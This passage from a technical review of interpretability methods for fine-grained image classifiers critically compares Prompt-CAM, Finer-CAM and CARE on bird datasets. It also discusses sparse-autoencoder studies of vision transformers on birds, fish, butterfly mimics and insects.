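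Prompt-CAM has a related difficulty with species that look alike. The true species' prompt must separate it from all 199 others on CUB, so it may not emphasize the small difference from its nearest lookalike. Chowdhury and colleagues offer a "focused" version that gives the last layer only the prompts of the two species being compared. The prompts attend to one another, so removing the others changes the scores and can change which attention heads rank highest. But within each head's map, the patches keep the same relative weights, because the prompt's query and the patches' keys stay the same. Finer-CAM, by contrast, computes a new map for each comparison.

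The claim that post hoc maps miss traits is fair for Grad-CAM as ordinarily used but too broad for all post hoc methods, since Finer-CAM can find traits without reducing accuracy. It is unclear whether Prompt-CAM or Finer-CAM finds them better, because the January 2025 comparison doesn't include Finer-CAM. Running both on the same DINO backbone and showing the maps to the same people could settle much of this.

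### What 35 people saw in the maps

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a study with people, comparing Prompt-CAM with the prototype models TesNet and ProtoConcepts. The 35 participants knew nothing about the methods. Each saw the top heatmaps or prototypes for a photograph, along with a list of the bird's traits from CUB's annotations, and ticked the traits that seemed highlighted. Participants recognised 60.49% of the listed traits for Prompt-CAM, 39.14% for TesNet and 30.39% for ProtoConcepts.

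That is a large difference, and it concerns whether a person can read the explanation, which insertion and deletion can't measure. But the study used only four photographs, according to the supplement by Chowdhury and colleagues, one each of a cardinal, a painted bunting, a rose-breasted grosbeak and a red-faced cormorant. More participants would make the averages for those four birds more precise, but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other species. All four have bold patches of colour, and none is a gull, the kind of bird a biologist would most want help with.

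Chowdhury and colleagues also don't mention decoys, which are listed traits that the map should not highlight. Without decoys, a participant looking at a blur over the whole bird could reasonably tick every trait. Grad-CAM might have done very well on this test, but it wasn't included. The supplement lists INTR's heatmaps among the materials but gives no percentage for INTR.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show why the model gave its answer. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give the example of X-rays in which every tumour image has a small cross at the bottom. A model will learn to look for the cross, and an accurate map will highlight it, but a user will call the map bad because they expected to see the tumour. Conversely, a map centred on the cardinal's red belly gets a tick whether or not the model used the belly to reach its answer.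 Because every method had classified all four photographs correctly, the study also couldn't test whether the maps help people notice a model's mistakes.

The other comparison with prototype models uses a single photograph of a lazuli bunting, for which Chowdhury and colleagues show each method's four strongest responses. Prompt-CAM's maps cover a wider range of traits, while the top three ProtoConcepts responses largely repeat one another. The example illustrates the difference well, but one image is too little to generalise from.

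### Accuracy and the hidden-trait reply

In return for its maps, Prompt-CAM makes more mistakes than linear probing. These are the accuracies with DINO, in per cent:

| Dataset | Linear probing, January 2025 | Prompt-CAM, January 2025 | Prompt-CAM, CVPR supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 78.6 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 82.4 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Oxford Pet | 92.4 | 87.6 | 91.3 |
| Birds-525 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 98.2 |

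The supplement's table has better figures than the January version, especially for dogs and pets, but its text still gives 71.9% for CUB, so the revision was incomplete. The gap between the later figures and January's linear-probing results is 5.4 points on CUB and little more than a point on dogs and pets.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as slight. On CUB, the January figures give Prompt-CAM an error rate of 28.1%, compared with 21.4% for linear probing, or about 390 more mistakes on 5,795 test photographs. They argue that Prompt-CAM should make these mistakes because it relies on local traits, which an awkward pose, an obstruction or bad light can hide. Linear probing can still use body shape or background. In one example, the red breast of a grosbeak is barely visible, and only linear probing identifies the bird correctly.

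They illustrate this explanation with a handful of photographs and don't count how often it holds. One example may not be a case of a hidden trait. It shows a painted bunting that is poorly lit, far from the camera and of the sex less common in CUB, presumably a female. Females are green and never have the male's blue head and red belly, so better light would not have revealed those traits. The model may rely too much on male traits to recognize the species. CUB records the locations of body parts in each photograph, so a researcher could check whether Prompt-CAM's extra errors are concentrated in photographs where the relevant part is hidden.

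Some evidence suggests that hidden traits aren't the main cause. According to the supplement by Chowdhury and colleagues, Prompt-CAM reaches 84.0% on the same CUB photographs when BioCLIP is the backbone. Training the backbone on more organisms evidently lets Prompt-CAM correctly classify hundreds of pictures that the DINO version got wrong. But with BioCLIP, accuracy on dog breeds falls from 81.1% to 73.1%.

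### What CARE adds

Wen and colleagues improved Prompt-CAM's accuracy without changing its backbone or how it makes predictions. During training, they added a second classifier, the teacher, which used three layers of a frozen DINOv2 and was trained alongside Prompt-CAM's prompts. The prompts learned to match the teacher's scores across all the species as well as the correct label. Two further penalties pushed the attention heads to attend to different places and to concentrate on fewer patches. After training, they discarded the teacher and made predictions with the class prompts alone.

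On CUB, Wen and colleagues report 74.1% accuracy for Prompt-CAM and 78.5% for CARE. Nearly all of the gain comes from the teacher, since using it without the two attention penalties gives 78.3%. Using the penalties without the teacher reduces accuracy to 73.4%, a small sign that constraining attention hurts performance. The gain is smaller on other datasets: 2.8 points on cars, 0.9 on pets and 0.6 on dogs. Wen and colleagues chose the teacher's layers and settings using CUB, so the gain there probably overstates CARE's advantage.

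The 74.1% that Wen and colleagues report for Prompt-CAM exactly matches the figure in the CVPR supplement, as do their Prompt-CAM results for dogs and pets. They state that they evaluated Prompt-CAM in the same DINOv2 setting as their own method, but not that they retrained it. The three matches suggest that they copied the numbers rather than replicating the results.

Linear probing reaches 89.6% in their table, 15.5 points above Prompt-CAM, so the accuracy given up for Prompt-CAM's maps looks much larger than it did with DINO. But linear probing results are sensitive to how the probe is trained. In the supplement to the Finer-CAM paper, Zhang and colleagues report only 66.4% for linear probing with DINOv2 on the same dataset. Anyone quoting a single figure for the accuracy lost to interpretability should say which linear probe they mean.

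The prototype models are respectably accurate. Wen and colleagues list TesNet at 77.7% on CUB, ahead of Prompt-CAM, with INTR at 71.8% and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, at 68.5%. They took these figures from published reports, so the backbones and training differ. Still, TesNet's accuracy is at least as good as Prompt-CAM's, although people in the four-bird study found its explanations much harder to read.

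CARE also scores higher than Prompt-CAM on insertion, with 0.86 against 0.79 on pets and 0.83 against 0.68 on dogs, while deletion scores change little. This is encouraging, but the teacher is an ordinary classifier with separate weights for each class, so it can use backgrounds and body shape. Training the prompts to imitate it could make their attention rely on the same shortcuts. Testing this would require checking whether the traits are visible in the additional photographs that CARE classifies correctly.

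## Traits in biological images: Prompt-CAM and the group's sparse autoencoders

Most of the biological examples in the Prompt-CAM paper are single photographs. They show what a biologist could learn from the maps, but not how often the method works.

### Orioles, cowbirds and an edited blackbird

For photographs of Baltimore orioles, the oriole prompt's two top-ranked maps cover the orange belly and the black wings. The bronzed cowbird prompt's maps for the same photographs cover the black wings and the head. A bronzed cowbird is dark all over. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the oriole shares some of the cowbird's traits, such as the dark wings, but not its breast colour, so the cowbird gets a lower score.

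That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the maps show, because the cowbird prompt would attend to some part of any image, even one without a bird. A map centred on the oriole's head doesn't prove that the head resembles a cowbird's.

In another example, the top maps for one Scott's oriole all cover the yellow belly, black head and black chest, whether the backbone is DINO, DINOv2 or BioCLIP. These backbones were trained in different ways, so their agreement suggests that the maps reflect the bird's features rather than the choice of backbone.

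The most informative demonstration uses a photograph of a red-winged blackbird. Prompt-CAM classified the bird correctly and highlighted its red wing patch. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the red out of the picture, the maps no longer highlighted that spot, and the prediction changed to bronzed cowbird.

The edit shows that the model needed the red patch to identify this bird. It is weaker evidence that the map is a good explanation, because a linear probe's prediction might also have changed, and a Grad-CAM blur over the whole bird would also have covered the patch. We would have more reason to trust the map if a control edit, repainting an area the map does not highlight, such as part of the tail, left the prediction unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues report one edited photograph and no control edit.

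### Comparing two species, and a key for fish

Chowdhury and colleagues use the focused version of Prompt-CAM, which takes only two species' prompts, to compare a bird they label "Bronzed Blackbird" (probably the bronzed cowbird, since CUB has no species by that name) with a scarlet tanager, a red-winged blackbird and a Brewer's blackbird. The more similar the other species is, the more traits the method highlights. Only the comparison with Brewer's blackbird requires the eye, which makes sense because male Brewer's blackbirds have pale yellow eyes and bronzed cowbirds have red ones.

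The shape of each head's map stays the same between comparisons, and only the number of heads needed changes. The result is still useful to a biologist who wants a short list of features that separate two particular birds.

Biologists also use taxonomic keys, which narrow an animal down to its family, then its genus, then its species. Chowdhury and colleagues imitated this with Fish Vista, a dataset of fish photographs. As their supplement explains, they first trained Prompt-CAM to sort all the fish by family. For each family they built a new dataset to sort by genus, and for each genus another to sort by species. Each step needs only new prompts and a new scoring vector. They show the results for one anemonefish:

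| Level | Groups shown | Traits highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Pomacentridae, Plesiopidae, Sphyraenidae | Tail and pelvic fin |
| Genus | *Amphiprion*, *Dascyllus*, *Abudefduf* | Pattern on the body and tail |
| Species | *A. clarkii*, *A. melanopus* | Pelvic fin and double stripe |

The January 2025 paper identifies this fish as *Amphiprion clarkii*, but the CVPR supplement calls its example *Amphiprion melanopus*. The double stripe suggests *clarkii*, which usually has two or three white bars, while an adult *melanopus* usually has one. The slip doesn't affect the method, but it is awkward because the example is about telling these two species apart.

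Chowdhury and colleagues call the fish result preliminary and don't check it against a published key. In the supplement, they also describe the approach as evolutionarily meaningful. The approach can't establish that, because people supplied the family tree, and a classifier trained on it will use any visible difference between the groups, including features that unrelated fish evolved separately.

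These demonstrations recover traits that biologists already knew, which is a reasonable start because known traits can be used to check the maps. To find a new trait, a biologist would need maps that repeatedly highlight a place the guides don't mention, and would then have to confirm the difference on specimens. The Prompt-CAM paper doesn't report such a case.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

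Prompt-CAM's maps show where a trait is, but the user has to guess whether the model responds to its colour, texture or outline. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help identify which. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to ViTs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, which appeared a month after the Prompt-CAM paper.

The difficulty they address is that the individual numbers in a patch's vector rarely mean anything alone. One number can help to represent many different things, and one thing can be spread over many numbers. An SAE rewrites the vector $x$ as a longer list of features, most of which are zero:

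$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

For the bird experiments, $x$ has 768 numbers and $f(x)$ has 24,576. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

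$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that push. Stevens and colleagues trained their SAE, which needs no labels, on 100 million patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of a frozen ViT.

For example, suppose a patch's vector is (3, 4), the feature "blue" has direction (1, 0), and the feature "striped" has direction (0, 1). The SAE can rebuild the vector with blue at 3 and striped at 4, for a penalty of 7. But if there is also a "blue and striped" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), setting it to 5 rebuilds the vector just as well for a penalty of 5. Training therefore favours the combined feature, though a biologist would probably prefer to record the colour and the stripes separately.

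The features have numbers instead of names, so people work out their meaning from example images. A user selects some patches, such as a blue jay's wing, and the software shows the pictures that most strongly activate the same features. If the pictures for one feature all contain blue feathers, the user calls that feature "blue feathers".

A few examples can give the wrong idea of what a feature detects. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that responded to several Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. CLIP had a feature that responded to Brazilian imagery much more reliably, and they attribute this to CLIP's training on captions.

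### Changing a feature inside the model

Stevens and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature. They encode a patch's vector, lower the value of one feature to get $f'$, and decode the result. They also add back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The edited vector is therefore

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f),$$

so the edit moves the vector along the feature's direction and leaves everything else as it was. The rest of the model then runs on $x'$.

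To test this on birds, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's [CLS] output, which reached 79.9% accuracy on CUB. They give four examples:

| Photograph | Feature suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

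The new predictions make sense, since each is a somewhat similar bird without the suppressed trait. Random damage to the vector would be unlikely to produce such a prediction four times. But people found these features by exploring the model by hand, and the February 2025 version gives no success rate across CUB.

The second experiment used semantic segmentation, which labels every part of a scene. Stevens and colleagues trained a linear layer on DINOv2's patch vectors to do this. It scored 35.1 out of 100 on mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. This is well below the best systems but good enough for testing edits. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph, the layer relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature also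 removed a van, so the name "car" was slightly too narrow for that feature.

The OSU NLP Group's code documentation, *Module contrib.semseg*, describes a more rigorous version of the test. For each kind of object, it measures the percentage of that object's patches that change label and the percentage of all other patches that do. It also compares a chosen SAE feature with two controls that the examples lack, a random SAE feature and a random direction. The February 2025 paper doesn't report these percentages.

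The documented test also sets the feature to minus two times its largest observed value. SAE feature values are never negative, so this edit can produce vectors unlike any the model normally handles. Deletion tests have the same problem when they replace pixels with grey or noise.

### Editing the photograph or the feature

Stevens and colleagues mention Prompt-CAM only in a list of methods that require retraining and can't analyse existing models, and they don't test it against SAEs. Their criticism is partly fair, because although Prompt-CAM leaves the backbone unchanged, it trains a new classifier, and its maps explain that classifier. A researcher who already has a bird classifier and wants to understand it would do better with an SAE.

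The SAE is a post hoc method that learns its features without labels, but the bird experiment still needed a classifier trained on species names. The SAE's features aren't specific to a species. "Blue feathers" is the same feature for a jay and a bunting, so the user must work out which features matter for each bird. Prompt-CAM provides a set of maps for every species from the start.

The blackbird and blue jay experiments both test causes, but they leave different things uncertain. The blackbird experiment edits the photograph, turning red pixels dark, so we know what changed in the picture but not what changed inside the model, where every later calculation can respond to the edit. The blue jay experiment edits a feature, so we know which direction changed, but we infer its meaning from example images. If the "blue feathers" feature also responds to a jay's crest, suppressing it weakens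 both signals, and the experiment can't separate them.

A researcher could combine the two methods. Prompt-CAM's last layer takes patch vectors from the layer before it, which is where Stevens and colleagues place their SAE. The researcher could suppress the "red feathers" feature at that point in a blackbird photograph and see whether the attention map moves away from the wing. If it did, that would suggest the head responds to the colour and not just to the shape of the wing. The SAE would need to be trained on Prompt-CAM's own patch vectors, because the earlier prompts alter them.

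### Fish parts, butterfly mimics and insect descriptions

Chao's three co-authors on the SAE paper took the method further into biology in a paper he did not co-author, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether SAEs can find biological features that nobody specified in advance, using features that biologists already know but that the SAE has no labels for.

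They trained an SAE on 56,300 fish photographs from Fish Vista, the collection that Chowdhury and colleagues used for their taxonomic key. They then checked its features against ten labelled body parts in other photographs. The best features for each part had a mean average precision of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and the method did worse on rare parts, which occupy few patches. This is a concern for finding traits, which are often small. The test also used body parts, such as the dorsal fin, rather than traits.

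Their butterfly experiment comes much closer to finding traits. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical in many places, and specialists tell them apart by small details of the wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked SAE features by a score they call selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of the two butterflies. The fraction $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the chance that the feature is stronger in a random image of one than in a random image of the other. If that chance is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8.

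For all three pairs of mimics they studied, the top feature matched a known diagnostic trait: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of its rays, or the position of the red patch on the forewing. For each pair, 60% to 100% of the top five features matched known traits. This is a harder test than the cardinals and buntings in the Prompt-CAM human study, because the mimics look alike. However, the expert who judged the matches was one of the authors, and the ranking, like Prompt-CAM, needs species labels.

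Beattie and colleagues say that finding unknown traits is future work. The ranking did identify one butterfly labelled *melpomene* that was actually an *erato*, and catching such errors is a small but practical use for a museum collection.

In *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, another paper Chao did not co-author, Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to describe traits. They look for features that make up a larger share of the active features for a species than for its genus. They draw a box around the patches where such a feature is active and ask a vision-language model to describe what is inside. This produced 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 images of insects and other arthropods.

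The boxes improved the descriptions. Three experts rated samples of 30 descriptions on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 3.15 without the SAE to 3.91 with it, using three images per description. But a plausible description doesn't necessarily distinguish a species. In the paper's examples, two spiders from different genera, *Thymoites guanicae* and *Agyneta straminicola*, get exactly the same text: "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented."

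Pahuja and colleagues also trained BioCLIP on the descriptions, which raised its accuracy on a separate insect dataset from 34.8% to 39.9%. Training it on just the species names raised accuracy to 39.6%, so the descriptions added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Limits of sparse autoencoders in vision

Researchers often choose between SAEs by how well they reconstruct vectors and how few features they use, but neither criterion measures whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) built a more direct test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divided images into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model used the captions to guess what a feature responds to, and used that guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to patches of other images. If the predictions match the real values, the feature probably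 has a meaning people can put into words. Chiaburu and colleagues checked this test in a user study.

Across three image collections, including CUB, the standard measures did not correlate with this score or with one another. Similarly, the experts' ratings in the insect paper were no better for its sparser SAEs. We would expect this from the blue-and-striped example, because the penalty favors short descriptions whether or not they suit a biologist. Stevens and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at the features, which is subjective but may be more sensible than relying on reconstruction error.

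SAEs have a different weakness when people want to use their features to control a model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that many features are hard to interpret or have little effect when changed, and that the concepts users want are often missing. Kulkarni removes the least useful features and adds new ones for concepts that the user names. This improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability, meaning how well changing a feature controls the output, by 14.5%, so making features easier to understand doesn't have to make them less effective. The tests used vision-language models and image generators, so we don't know whether the gains would carry over to telling species apart.

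If an SAE has no feature for the colour of a gull's legs, there is nothing a biologist can suppress to test whether the model relies on leg colour. Kulkarni's method can add the feature, but the biologist has to name the trait first, so the method doesn't help find traits that nobody has noticed.
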